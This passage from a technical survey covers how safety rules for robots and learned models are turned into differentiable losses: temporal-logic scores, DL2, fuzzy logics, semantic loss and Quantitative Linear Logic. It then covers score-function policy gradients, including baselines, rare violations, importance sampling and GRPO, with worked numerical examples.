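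Kapoor and colleagues timed both libraries on six formulas and trajectories of up to 512 steps. On a GPU, STLCG++ typically took about 95% less time than the older method in JAX and 85% less in PyTorch. But its memory use grows with the square of the trajectory's length, or with its cube for "until". At 512 steps, a cubic grid has about 134 million entries. On a CPU, the JAX version of "until" took about nine times as long as the older method.

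Processing all the steps together also avoids an error in the weighted mean, whose result can change when values are combined in stages. The log-sum-exp maximum gives the same answer either way. With k = 1, the weighted mean of 1, 0 and 0 is 0.58, but combining the first two values and then the third gives 0.49 if the 1 comes first and 0.73 if it comes last. In a step-by-step calculation, the score and its gradient would therefore depend on when an event happened, even if the rule does not depend on timing.

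STLCG++ can also differentiate with respect to the time window. It replaces the window's hard edges with sigmoids, so gradient descent can adjust when a condition has to hold. In one planning example, the optimiser jointly chose a robot's path and the period the robot would spend in a target region. This is useful when the timing is a preference. If a safety rule fixes the window, the window has to be held constant during training, because the optimiser could otherwise satisfy the rule by shortening it.

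The library can also steer a diffusion model as it generates paths. Kapoor and colleagues tried this with two formulas, and only 52% of the paths satisfied one and 63% the other.

### Machine-checked proofs

A programming mistake in a score can be hard to notice, because training may still appear to work. Chevallier and colleagues therefore defined GradSTL in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated its code automatically from the verified definitions. PyTorch can call this code to get the score and its gradient.

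GradSTL also handles measurements taken at irregular times, whereas STLCG and STLCG++ assume equal intervals. At each measurement, it shifts the time window by the time elapsed since the previous one. If a condition must hold between 5 and 10 seconds from now and the next measurement comes 2.3 seconds later, the window becomes 2.7 to 7.7 seconds. A measurement counts when the shifted window includes zero.

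Isabelle checked two main theorems, that the gradient is correct for any positive amount of smoothing and that the sign of the score is correct in the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. The second theorem does not cover the smoothed score that training uses. Because GradSTL uses the log-sum-exp maximum, a trajectory that breaks the rule can still get a positive score.

Chevallier and colleagues demonstrated GradSTL on a simulated medical robot. The robot had 50 seconds to collect medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bedside and return to its dock. It had to spend 5 seconds at each of the first two places, obey a speed limit and avoid the furniture. The initial path went straight through obstacles, but after 500 gradient steps it satisfied the formula. This single path was checked at only 50 moments, so the robot could still hit a chair between checks. To reduce that risk, they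 placed more of the checks where the original path crossed the most obstacles.

### Brief violations in long trajectories

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that "until" makes the false-success problem especially likely. Suppose a robot arm must stay out of a person's zone until it picks up a part, which it may do at any of 51 steps. If the arm has already entered the zone, the rule is broken whichever step it chooses, so all 51 options can have the same negative score. The log-sum-exp maximum then adds ln(51)/k to that score, or 0.39 at k = 10, which can turn it positive.

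The smooth maximum becomes sound if we subtract its largest possible error, ln(m)/k, but most of the gradient can still go to steps that already obey the rule. Suppose the robot from the earlier example waits 1.3 m from the person for another 100 steps. At k = 10, the share of the gradient that goes to its two violations falls from 96% to 21%.

Increasing the sharpness as trajectories get longer keeps the maximum error constant, but Damera and colleagues prove that the violations' share still shrinks towards zero if their scores differ from the others by less than that error.

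Their solution is based on *sparsemax*, a function that can give some entries a weight of exactly zero. The smooth minimum is

min over p of [Σ pᵢaᵢ + (γ/2) Σ pᵢ²] − γ/2,

where the weights pᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and γ controls the smoothing. The first term favours putting all the weight on the lowest score, while the second favours spreading it out. Subtracting γ/2 ensures that the result never exceeds the exact minimum. It is also never more than γ/2 below it, however long the trajectory.

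With γ = 0.4, the five-step robot scores about −0.256. The third step gets 62.5% of the gradient, the fourth gets 37.5%, and the others get none. Adding 100 waiting steps at 1.3 m changes neither the score nor these shares. In general, if n steps score at least Δ lower than all the others, they receive at least nΔ/γ of the gradient, up to 100%.

Damera and colleagues tested this with a simulated seven-joint arm working beside a person. The arm entered the person's zone for about 0.3 seconds before picking up a part, then waited outside. The table gives the score of the "until" rule and the share of the gradient that went to the steps inside the zone. The power means are a later generalisation of AGM.

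| Score | Value (exact: −0.050) | Gradient share, 10 s task | Gradient share, 80 s task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | +0.023 | 21.6% | 3.6% |
| Log-sum-exp, made sound | −0.177 | 21.6% | 3.6% |
| Power means, plain averaging | −0.0006 | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| Power means, close to minimum and maximum | −0.029 | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Sparsemax | −0.220 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each score to correct the arm's motion at 16 pairs of pick-up and handover locations. With sparsemax, the median run first satisfied the rule after one or two updates, regardless of task length. The sound log-sum-exp score took about 5 updates for 10-second tasks and 17 to 20 for 40-second tasks. The second version of the power means was as fast as sparsemax, but its final trajectories barely satisfied the rule. Sparsemax's trajectories satisfied it by a clear margin because the sparsemax score is lower than the exact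 one.

The same difference appeared when the optimiser searched for the path that took a simulated wheeled robot the least effort. With the ordinary log-sum-exp score, the path went 5.8 cm into a forbidden region. The sound log-sum-exp and sparsemax scores kept the robot 4.5 cm and 8.7 cm outside it, respectively.

Sparsemax's extra caution can be a disadvantage in tight spaces, where it may reject every safe path. In 3 of 32 runs of the 40-second arm task, the optimiser never found a motion that sparsemax accepted. The optimiser also can't tell when a step with zero weight is about to become a violation. Damera and colleagues claim the speed advantage only for simple gradient methods, which don't use curvature.

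### Unfinished trajectories

A robot often has to score a plan before the task is finished. Many controllers repeatedly plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first action and plan again. If the task is to put a part in a bin within 10 seconds, a 2-second plan may leave the task unfinished but still possible. Ordinary STL would count this as a failure.

*Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, October 2026) uses three verdicts: true, false and unknown. Suppose the robot must stay at least 1.2 m from a person for ten steps. After distances of 2.0 and 1.3 m, the verdict is unknown. After the third distance, 1.0 m, it becomes false and stays false whatever happens next.

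The verdicts change in jumps, so they give no gradient. One way to smooth them is to represent false, unknown and true as −1, 0 and 1, and find a polynomial that gives the right result for every combination of these values. Matheu and colleagues show why this can mislead an optimiser. If one condition is unknown and the other has value x, their polynomial for "and" equals ½(x − x²). As x rises from 0.5 to 1, the score falls from 0.125 to 0, even though the condition is becoming more clearly true.

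They instead add random noise to each measurement and calculate the probability of each verdict. A predicate with score f is true with probability σ(2(f − δ)/τ), where δ is the width of the uncertain zone on each side of the limit and τ sets the amount of noise. They pass these probabilities through the formula by tracking the mean of each verdict and the mean of its square, which together determine the probability of "true". Without noise, the calculation gives the exact verdict.

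For "always", this means multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps, as in the earlier CartPole survival score. With δ = 0 and τ = 0.2 m, the robot's five-step path has a probability of 0.023. The optimiser works with the logarithm of the probability, because products of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent.

The calculation assumes that the two inputs to each "and" or "or" are independent. The assumption fails when the same measurement appears in several parts of a formula, as it does in Matheu and colleagues' illustration. The smooth score then only approximates the probability.

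They tested the method on two simulated tasks with a seven-joint arm. In the first, the arm had to pick up an item, show it to a scanner and drop it in a bin. Starting from the best of four random attempts, the optimiser found a plan with a satisfaction score of 0.9998 in 4.7 minutes. In the second, the arm sorted items from a conveyor belt and had to switch bins when a co-worker reached into the first one. It completed the task with a satisfaction score of 0.9999.

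In the sorting task, the final verdict on the safety rule was "unknown", with an estimated probability of 0.80 that the arm had not broken it. The controller was also far too slow for a real robot. Each round of planning took 2.4 to 3.5 seconds, while the simulated arm needed a new command every 0.05 seconds.

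## Compound rules: translating logical formulas into losses

Many rules combine several conditions, such as "if a person is within 2 m, move at no more than 0.5 m/s". A *differentiable logic* turns such a rule into a loss. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a language for writing rules plus a translation of them into loss functions.

The translation first turns each comparison, such as "speed ≤ 0.5", into a number. It then replaces each "and" or "or" with an operation that combines the numbers for its parts, until a single number remains for the whole rule. Signal temporal logic scores work the same way, with a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". Training usually multiplies the rule's loss by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss.

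### DL2

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović et al., 2019) introduces a differentiable logic for neural networks in which a satisfied rule has a loss of 0 and a broken rule has a positive loss. In the table, L(A) is the loss of formula A, and ξ is a positive constant.

| Formula | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ y | max(x − y, 0) | 1 in x and −1 in y if broken, otherwise 0 |
| x ≠ y | ξ if x = y, otherwise 0 | 0 |
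| x < y | Loss of "x ≤ y and x ≠ y" | As for x ≤ y |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) | 1 for each part |
| A or B | L(A) × L(B) | L(B) for A, L(A) for B |

A sum of two losses is 0 only if both are 0, and a product is 0 if at least one is. The loss of a whole formula is therefore 0 exactly when the formula holds. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) objects that this guarantee has little practical use because training never brings the loss to exactly 0.

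DL2 has no operation for "not", so it first rewrites "not (A and B)" as "not A or not B", and "not (x ≤ y)" as "y < x", until no "not" remains. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) attributes the lack of this operation to the range of the losses, which runs from 0 to infinity. For example, a robot moving at 0.1 m/s and one moving at 0.4 m/s both have a loss of 0 for "at most 0.5 m/s", so you can't tell from that loss which robot is closer to breaking the limit.

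### Slowing down near a person

DL2 rewrites "if A then B" as "not A or B". The robot's rule becomes "the distance is more than 2 m, or the speed is at most 0.5 m/s". Except at exactly 2 m, where ξ comes in, its loss is

L = max(2 − d, 0) × max(v − 0.5, 0),

where d is the distance in metres and v is the speed in m/s. At 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s, the loss is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. Its slope is −1.0 in distance and 0.5 in speed, so training pushes twice as hard towards moving away as towards slowing down. This happens because each factor's slope equals the size of the other factor, which gives the smaller shortfall the larger slope.

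If gradient descent could adjust the distance and speed directly, in very small steps, the robot would reach the 2 m boundary while still moving at about 1.37 m/s. Just beyond the boundary, the loss is 0 and training stops. The robot would have satisfied the rule by making the rule's condition false, while barely slowing down.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the rule. The engineer may want the robot to back away from people, but the rule also allows it to race past them at a distance of 2.01 m. The problem is worse if a neural network estimates the distance and the gradient reaches that network, because training can then lower the loss by making the network overestimate distances, without making the person any safer.

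An engineer can prevent this by treating the condition as a constant when differentiating, so that only the speed gets a gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to speed is still 0.5 at 1.5 m but shrinks to 0.01 at 1.99 m, however fast the robot is moving. A robot travelling at 3 m/s at 1.99 m has a loss of only 0.025, so a serious violation can have a low DL2 loss.

### Changing the units

DL2's "and" adds the losses of its parts, so their relative weight depends on the units. If the rule is "stay at least 2 m away and move at no more than 0.5 m/s", the same robot is 0.5 m too close and 1.0 m/s too fast. Its loss is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and speed accounts for two-thirds of it. With distance in centimetres, the loss is 50 + 1.0 = 51, and distance accounts for 98% of it.

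Changing the units of distance can reverse the direction of training. Suppose that raising one of the policy's parameters by one unit adds 0.1 m to the distance and 0.15 m/s to the speed. With distance in metres, the loss rises by 0.05, so training lowers the parameter. Converting only the distance to centimetres makes the loss fall by 9.85, so training raises the parameter instead.

The "or" in the person-and-speed rule does not have this problem, because switching to centimetres multiplies the whole product by 100 and leaves the balance between distance and speed unchanged.

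When Fischer and colleagues searched for inputs that break a rule, they found that if two terms in a sum differ greatly in size, gradient descent tends to reduce only one of them. Where one term only limits how far an input may move, they remove it from the loss and enforce the limit after each step instead. Ye and colleagues address the difference in size in their driving planner by dividing each shortfall by a typical size for that violation.

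Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, use a relative measure for fuzzy logics. They give "x ≤ y" the truth value

1 − max(x − y, 0)/(|x| + |y| + 0.05).

The comparisons 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 then both fall short of full truth by about 0.024, whereas their DL2 losses are 1 and 1,000. But the relative measure depends on the scale's zero point. Exceeding a limit of 20 °C by one degree gives a shortfall of 0.024 in Celsius but only 0.0017 in kelvin.

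### Fuzzy logics

*Fuzzy logics* give each statement a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Logicians developed them to reason about vague ideas such as "tall". The loss is usually 1 minus the formula's truth value. The table gives three common versions, where a and b are the truth values of A and B, and "not A" has truth value 1 − a.

| Logic | A and B | Slopes for a and b | A or B | Slopes for a and b |
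|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 1 for the lower value, 0 for the other | max(a, b) | 1 for the higher value, 0 for the other |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | Both 1 if a + b > 1, otherwise 0 | min(a + b, 1) | Both 1 if a + b < 1, otherwise 0 |
| Product | ab | b and a | a + b − ab | 1 − b and 1 − a |

For the person-and-speed rule, the result depends on how the engineer writes it. Under the relative measure, "within 2 m" has a truth value of 1 and a slope of 0 at 1.5 m, so "not within 2 m" has a truth value and slope of 0. All three logics give "not within 2 m, or at most 0.5 m/s" a loss of about 0.49, and training only slows the robot down.

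If the engineer instead writes "at least 2 m away, or at most 0.5 m/s", the meaning changes only at exactly 2 m. But the two parts now have truth values of 0.86 and 0.51, and the logics give different results.

| Logic | Loss | Slope in distance (per m) | Slope in speed (per m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gödel | 0.14 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.07 | −0.16 | 0.04 |

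Łukasiewicz logic evaluates "or" by adding the two truth values. Here the sum exceeds 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied even though the robot is both too close and too fast. With Gödel logic, the gradient acts only on distance, because that condition is closer to being true. With product logic, it acts on both distance and speed, and the loss for "or" is the product of the two conditions' losses, as in DL2.

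### Ravens and false conditions

Fuzzy logics also have several ways to translate "if A then B" directly. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares them using the rule "all ravens are black". If an image classifier reports a raven that is not black, training can satisfy the rule equally well by making the classifier more confident that the object is black or less confident that it is a raven.

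In the table, a is the classifier's confidence that the object is a raven, and c is its confidence that the object is black. Each pair of slopes lists the slope of the truth value with respect to a, then with respect to c.

| Translation | Truth value | Slopes at a = 0.9, c = 0.2 | Slopes at a = 0.1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
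| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | −0.8, 0.9 | −1, 0.1 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | −0.25, 1.11 | 0, 10 |

In the last column, the classifier assigns low probability to both "raven" and "black". The Gödel and Goguen translations still push the probability of "black" up. The Reichenbach translation, which is "not A or B" in product logic, mostly lowers the probability of "raven".

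Van Krieken and colleagues argue that lowering this confidence is often the right correction, because most objects that are not black are not ravens. This argument applies poorly to a safety rule, because even if most objects near a robot are not people, wrongly deciding that nobody is there can do far more harm than slowing down unnecessarily.

Flinkow and colleagues (2023) compared translations by training classifiers on rules such as "if an image might be a car, it should look more like a truck than a dog". With similar rules about clothes on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the Gödel translation raised the share of images satisfying the rules from 84% to 91%, but classification accuracy fell from 78% to 63%. The Reichenbach translation raised the share to 93%, with an accuracy of 77%.

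Part of that difference may come from the weight λ, which was 3.0 for Gödel and 0.8 for Reichenbach. Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights for each logic and found that a poorly chosen weight could make a translation with good gradients perform worse than one with bad gradients.

No single fuzzy logic provides the best version of every operation. Van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvements by mixing operations from different logics, although these mixtures break some ordinary logical laws. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) recommends the product "or", the Reichenbach implication and, for rules that must hold in every case, the sum of the logarithms of the truth values.

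### Semantic loss

Equivalent formulas can have different losses in both DL2 and the fuzzy logics. In DL2, "A and A" has twice the loss of A. In the product logic, "A or not A" has a truth value of 0.75 when A has a truth value of 0.5, although the formula is always true in classical logic.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this by using probabilities. They treat the network's outputs as the probabilities of independent yes-or-no statements, add up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy the rule, and take the negative logarithm:

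L = −ln Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ).

The sum runs over the satisfying combinations. For each combination, the first product covers the true statements and the second covers the false ones. Equivalent formulas have the same satisfying combinations, so they have the same loss.

For example, suppose a car must choose exactly one of three lanes, and a network gives the lanes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that the car chooses only the first lane is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, and the corresponding probabilities for the other two are 0.054 and 0.024. These add up to 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582 ≈ 0.54. Raising the first lane's probability and lowering the others reduces the loss.

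Xu and colleagues used this "exactly one" rule to learn from unlabelled images by training the network to assign each image confidently to one class. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the logical formula.

Semantic loss can take a lot of computation when rules are complicated. Twenty yes-or-no statements have over a million combinations to check, although specialised algorithms can exploit the structure of some rules. Semantic loss also needs a probability for every statement, which a robot's distance and speed do not provide by themselves.

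A loss based on the probability of satisfying a rule also does not prevent a network from satisfying the rule by making its condition false. For "if A then B", this probability is 1 − a(1 − c), where a and c are the probabilities of A and B. This is the Reichenbach formula again. Lowering a therefore reduces the loss unless c is already 1.

### Where the gradient disappears

The most damaging case is a broken rule with no gradient. In Łukasiewicz logic, the score for "A and B" is flat whenever the two truth values add up to 1 or less. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two values that should both be 1 but start at 0.2. The fuzzy score has zero gradient there, while minimizing the DL2 loss raises both values.

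The Łukasiewicz "and" quickly becomes less likely to have a nonzero gradient as the number of conditions grows. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that if n truth values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gradient is nonzero in only 1/n! of cases, which is one in 120 for five conditions and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

The product "and" has only a weak gradient in these cases. If both truth values are 0.1, each slope is also 0.1, so the gradient is weakest when both conditions are furthest from being true. Taking the logarithm fixes this, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b and the slope for a becomes 1/a, or 10 in the example.

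Gödel logic has the same weakness as exact robustness. Its gradient reaches only one part of a formula at a time, no matter how many conditions the formula combines.

This can trap training between two conditions. For example, in "(A or B) and (not A or C)", with truth values a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the gradient first raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second condition becomes the weaker one, and the gradient lowers a again to strengthen "not A". The value of a then hovers around 0.5, although raising both a and c would satisfy the formula. In van Krieken and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent found a best solution for this formula from 88.8% of random starting points.

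Like max(0, z), a DL2 loss is flat once the rule holds, and the same happens in fuzzy logics when the truth value of a comparison reaches 1. The loss then provides no gradient for adding a safety margin.

The flatness matters more when training searches for nearby inputs that break the rule. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, search by increasing the rule's loss. If the rule holds at the starting point and everywhere close to it, the DL2 loss is flat and the search has no direction to follow. Fischer and colleagues' original method avoids this problem by minimising the loss of the rule's negation. That loss is positive while the rule holds, so it can have a gradient pointing towards a violation.

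### Quantitative Linear Logic

*Quantitative Linear Logic* (QLL) uses scores from minus infinity to infinity. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 or less counts as satisfied, as with the violation margin z. "Not A" simply reverses the sign of A's score. For scores a and b, the other operations are

- A and B: (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- A or B: −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

These are the log-sum-exp functions used for temporal logic, with the signs reversed because lower scores are better here. The *hardness* p works like 1/T. As p grows, "and" approaches the maximum of the two scores, and "or" approaches the minimum.

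The slopes with respect to a are

- A and B: e^(pa)/(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- A or B: e^(−pa)/(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

"And" therefore gives most of the gradient to the more badly broken condition, and "or" gives most of it to the condition easier to satisfy. Both slopes are always positive, so the operations have shadow-lifting, and the gradient stays nonzero even when the rule is satisfied.

For the person-and-speed rule, written as "not A or B", the two scores are 2 − d = 0.5 and v − 0.5 = 1.0. With p = 5, QLL gives a loss of about 0.48, with slopes of −0.92 in distance and 0.08 in speed. The push towards moving away is about 12 times as strong as the push towards slowing down, compared with twice as strong in DL2. QLL's smoother gradients thus make the robot more likely to satisfy this rule by moving away, which makes the condition false.

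QLL keeps many of the laws of ordinary logic. The order and grouping of conditions in an "and" or "or" do not affect the result, two "nots" cancel, and "not (A and B)" equals "not A or not B". However, QLL is not idempotent, since "A and A" scores ln(2)/p more than A, and "A or A" scores ln(2)/p less. The difference is 0.14 at p = 5 and 0.07 at p = 10. Some such trade-off is unavoidable, because Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that no "and" can combine idempotence, shadow-lifting and independence from grouping.

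Capucci and colleagues built a proof system around these operations in which each proof has a numerical validity. For example, the proof that "A or A" implies A has a validity of 2^(−1/p), which is ½ at p = 1 and approaches 1 as the hardness increases. They used the system to prove an adequacy theorem that connects a rule's loss to how provable the rule is.

QLL can give different values to logically equivalent formulas. In ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". If all three scores are 0 and p = 1, QLL gives 0.41 for the first formula and 0 for the second.

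As in temporal logic, the smooth "or" can score a violated rule as satisfied. If the robot is 10 cm too close and 0.1 m/s too fast, both scores are 0.1, but their combined score at p = 5 is −0.04. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a score of 0 or less corresponds exactly to a satisfied rule only when p is infinite, but training uses a finite p.

Their separate operation for "if A then B" is b − a, which is satisfied only when B is at least as true as A. This is stricter than the robot's rule in some situations. At 1.5 m and 0.4 m/s, the robot obeys the speed limit, but the score is −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4, a violation. An engineer who wants the original rule has to write it as "not A or B".

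Units matter more in QLL than in DL2, because the scores are exponents. With distance in centimetres, the scores for the person-and-speed rule become 50 and 1.0. Almost all the gradient then goes to speed, because speed now appears easier to satisfy. At p = 5, distance's share of the gradient is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

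## Keeping the rule discrete: score-function policy gradients

Score-function methods leave the original rule unchanged and lower the expected number of violations, which varies smoothly when the policy is stochastic. They usually need many more runs than training on a relaxation.

Suppose a robot can pass a person by a narrow route, which always produces two violations, or a wide route, which produces none. The policy takes the narrow route with probability p = σ(θ). Each run produces either 0 or 2 violations, but the expected number is 2σ(θ), a smooth function of θ with slope 2p(1 − p).

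The same is true in general. If c(τ) is the number of violations in trajectory τ, and p_θ(τ) is the probability that the policy produces that trajectory, the expected count is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) c(τ).

Each c(τ) is a fixed number, even if c changes abruptly between trajectories. Only the trajectory probabilities depend on θ, so J is normally smooth in θ whenever they are.

### Deriving the estimator

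The sum runs over far too many trajectories to compute, so the gradient has to come from a sample of them. The derivation turns the gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

1. Differentiate the sum term by term. The counts are constants, so ∇J = Σ c(τ) ∇p_θ(τ).
2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p = ∇p/p, so ∇p = p ∇log p.
3. Substitute this into the sum: ∇J = Σ p_θ(τ) c(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ). This is the expected value of c(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ).
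4. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action and each resulting state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on θ. Therefore ∇log p_θ(τ) = Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t), where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy takes action a_t in state s_t.
5. Run the policy N times, multiply each run's violation count by its sum from step 4, and average the results.

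For the two routes, ∇log p is 1 − p when the robot takes the narrow one and −p when it takes the wide one. Multiplying each value by the route's violation count and averaging over the routes gives p × 2 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p) = 2p(1 − p), which matches the slope of the expected count.

Statisticians call ∇log p the *score*, which gives the estimator its name. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) traces the estimator to several groups in the 1960s, including one designing nuclear reactors. Reinforcement learning researchers often call it REINFORCE, after Ronald Williams's 1992 algorithm.

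The derivation doesn't use the rule's slope, so the violation count need not be continuous, as Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) note in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. The environment's equations drop out in step 4, so the method also works with a simulator that returns only a final count. The pathwise estimator, by contrast, differentiates through each simulated outcome and therefore needs the rule's slope there.

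The policy has to be random, with differentiable log-probabilities. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (Levy and Ermon, 2018) points out that the method does not apply to a deterministic policy. Language models meet the requirement because they compute a probability for every possible next word.

Step 1 can fail if θ changes which actions are possible. Suppose a robot picks its speed uniformly at random between 0 and θ m/s, and the limit is 0.5 m/s. At θ = 1, the derivative of the violation probability with respect to θ is 0.5, but the estimator's average is −0.5, so training to reduce violations would raise the top speed. Mohamed and colleagues demonstrate the same failure when estimating the gradient of such a distribution's mean. Normal distributions avoid it because every speed is possible for any θ.

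### Subtracting a baseline

The estimates are noisy. In the earlier example, the robot's sideways position varies around its planned path with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the expected number of violations falls by about 5.4 per metre as the path moves away from the person. A run that ends up 15 cm closer to the person than planned has three violations and contributes −45 per metre to the estimate, while one that ends up 15 cm farther away has one violation and contributes +15 per metre, which has the wrong sign.

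Subtracting a *baseline* of 2 from each count makes both contributions −15. Over all runs, the baseline reduces the standard deviation of a single estimate from about 21 to 9.5 per metre, so about a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

The baseline does not change the average. For any constant b, the subtracted term has an expected value of

b Σ p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = b Σ ∇p_θ(τ) = b ∇(Σ p_θ(τ)) = b ∇1 = 0,

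because the probabilities always add up to 1. The same argument works at each step for a baseline that depends on the current state, as long as it does not depend on the action the policy is about to take. It also allows an engineer to leave out violations that happened before an action, since the action could not have caused them.

*Collective is different* (2025), a paper on how groups of cells form patterns, derives the best constant baseline as an average that weights each outcome by the squared size of its score. For the robot, this gives 1.87 instead of the ordinary average count, 1.98, and the difference in noise is negligible.

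### When violations are rare

Suppose a policy breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 trajectories, and each update uses a batch of 256. About 77% of batches (0.999²⁵⁶) will contain no violations. Every violation count in such a batch is zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero. A fixed baseline would make the estimate nonzero but only by adding noise, because it would give all 256 trajectories the same weight and the batch would still contain no information about which actions lead to violations.

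About 20% of batches contain exactly one violation. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that a single occurrence of an outcome with probability q contributes 1/(Nq) times that outcome's average share of the gradient, which is 3.9 times here. The rule therefore has no effect on most updates, and a few overcorrect for one run, including the actions in it that had nothing to do with the violation.

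This problem gets worse as training succeeds, because violations become rarer. At one violation per 10,000 trajectories, 97% of batches of 256 contain none. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) started with a simulated four-legged robot that failed only about once in 2,800 runs. At that rate, 91% of batches of the same size would contain no failure.

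Larger batches reduce the noise slowly, because halving it takes four times as many runs. If one run in 1,000 violates the rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation takes about 3,000 runs, and measuring the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000.

A constant baseline barely helps when violations are rare and only violating runs are penalized. If one run in 1,000 violates the rule, the penalty is 1, and the scores of violating and compliant runs are similar in size, the best baseline is about 0.001 and lowers the variance by only 0.1%. The baseline matters much more if the engineer instead gives compliant runs a reward of 1 and violating runs 0. Without a baseline, the 999 compliant runs in every 1,000 then add noise to the gradient estimate, making its variance about 1,000 times larger. Subtracting 0.999 from every reward removes this extra noise.

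A *critic* is a second model that predicts how many violations will follow from a given state. It can predict a likely violation when a robot is heading towards someone, even if that particular run ended safely, so it provides information from earlier violations in batches that have none. Using its prediction only as a baseline adds no bias. Using it in place of the observed count reduces noise further, but any error in the critic then biases the gradient. The critic also has to learn from rare violations.

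*Importance sampling* makes violations more common in training and weights the runs to correct for this. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van in one simulated scenario in 500, and the robot gets too close in half of those cases and in no others. The violation rate is one per 1,000 runs. If the engineer uses this scenario in half of all runs, a batch of 256 contains about 64 violations. Each run with the van gets a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and every other run gets 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. The weighted average is still correct, and estimating the violation rate as precisely with ordinary runs would take 333 times as many.

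Leaving out the weights changes the objective. Kim and Barke show that training then behaves as if the engineer had multiplied each outcome's score by its oversampling factor. In the example, a violation near the van would count 250 times as much, and a violation anywhere else would count about half as much.

The weights can also add noise. If the sampler draws a kind of violation too rarely, most batches contain no examples of it, and when one does appear, its large weight dominates the update. When the engineer changes the odds at every step, a run's weight is the product of its step weights, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000.

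*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) trains the sampler alongside the policy, so that a simulated helicopter, for example, meets dangerous winds more often. This method learned better and faster than an ordinary policy gradient. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to testing, and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than its baselines to estimate the probability of rare events.

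He and colleagues trained a model to predict failures and used it to choose risky training scenarios. A simulated robot arm stacked cubes and inserted pegs while outside forces disturbed it. Twelve rounds of training on the chosen scenarios reduced its failure rate from 5.84% to 2.34%, while 12 rounds on randomly chosen disturbances reduced it to 3.36%. Their correction for oversampling risky scenarios is only approximate because it reweights a limited set of stored runs, and their updates include terms besides the policy gradient. The result therefore supports seeking out risky cases, but it isn't evidence for an unbiased estimator.

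### Scoring several answers to one prompt

A critic for a large language model is often another large language model, which greatly increases the memory and computation needed for training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which avoids this by generating several answers to the same prompt and using their average score as the baseline. The usual version also divides the difference between each score and the baseline by the standard deviation of the scores.

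Suppose a rule checker gives each compliant answer 1 and each violating answer 0, and one of eight answers breaks the rule. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The violating answer gets a value of −2.65, and each of the others gets 0.38. Training lowers the probability of the violating answer and raises the probabilities of the rest.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from REINFORCE. Each answer's own score is part of the average used as its baseline, which slightly biases the gradient estimate. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the expected gradient, to seven-eighths of its true size with eight answers. The division changes the gradient more because it gives different prompts different weights, so GRPO does not follow the exact gradient of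 the average violation rate.

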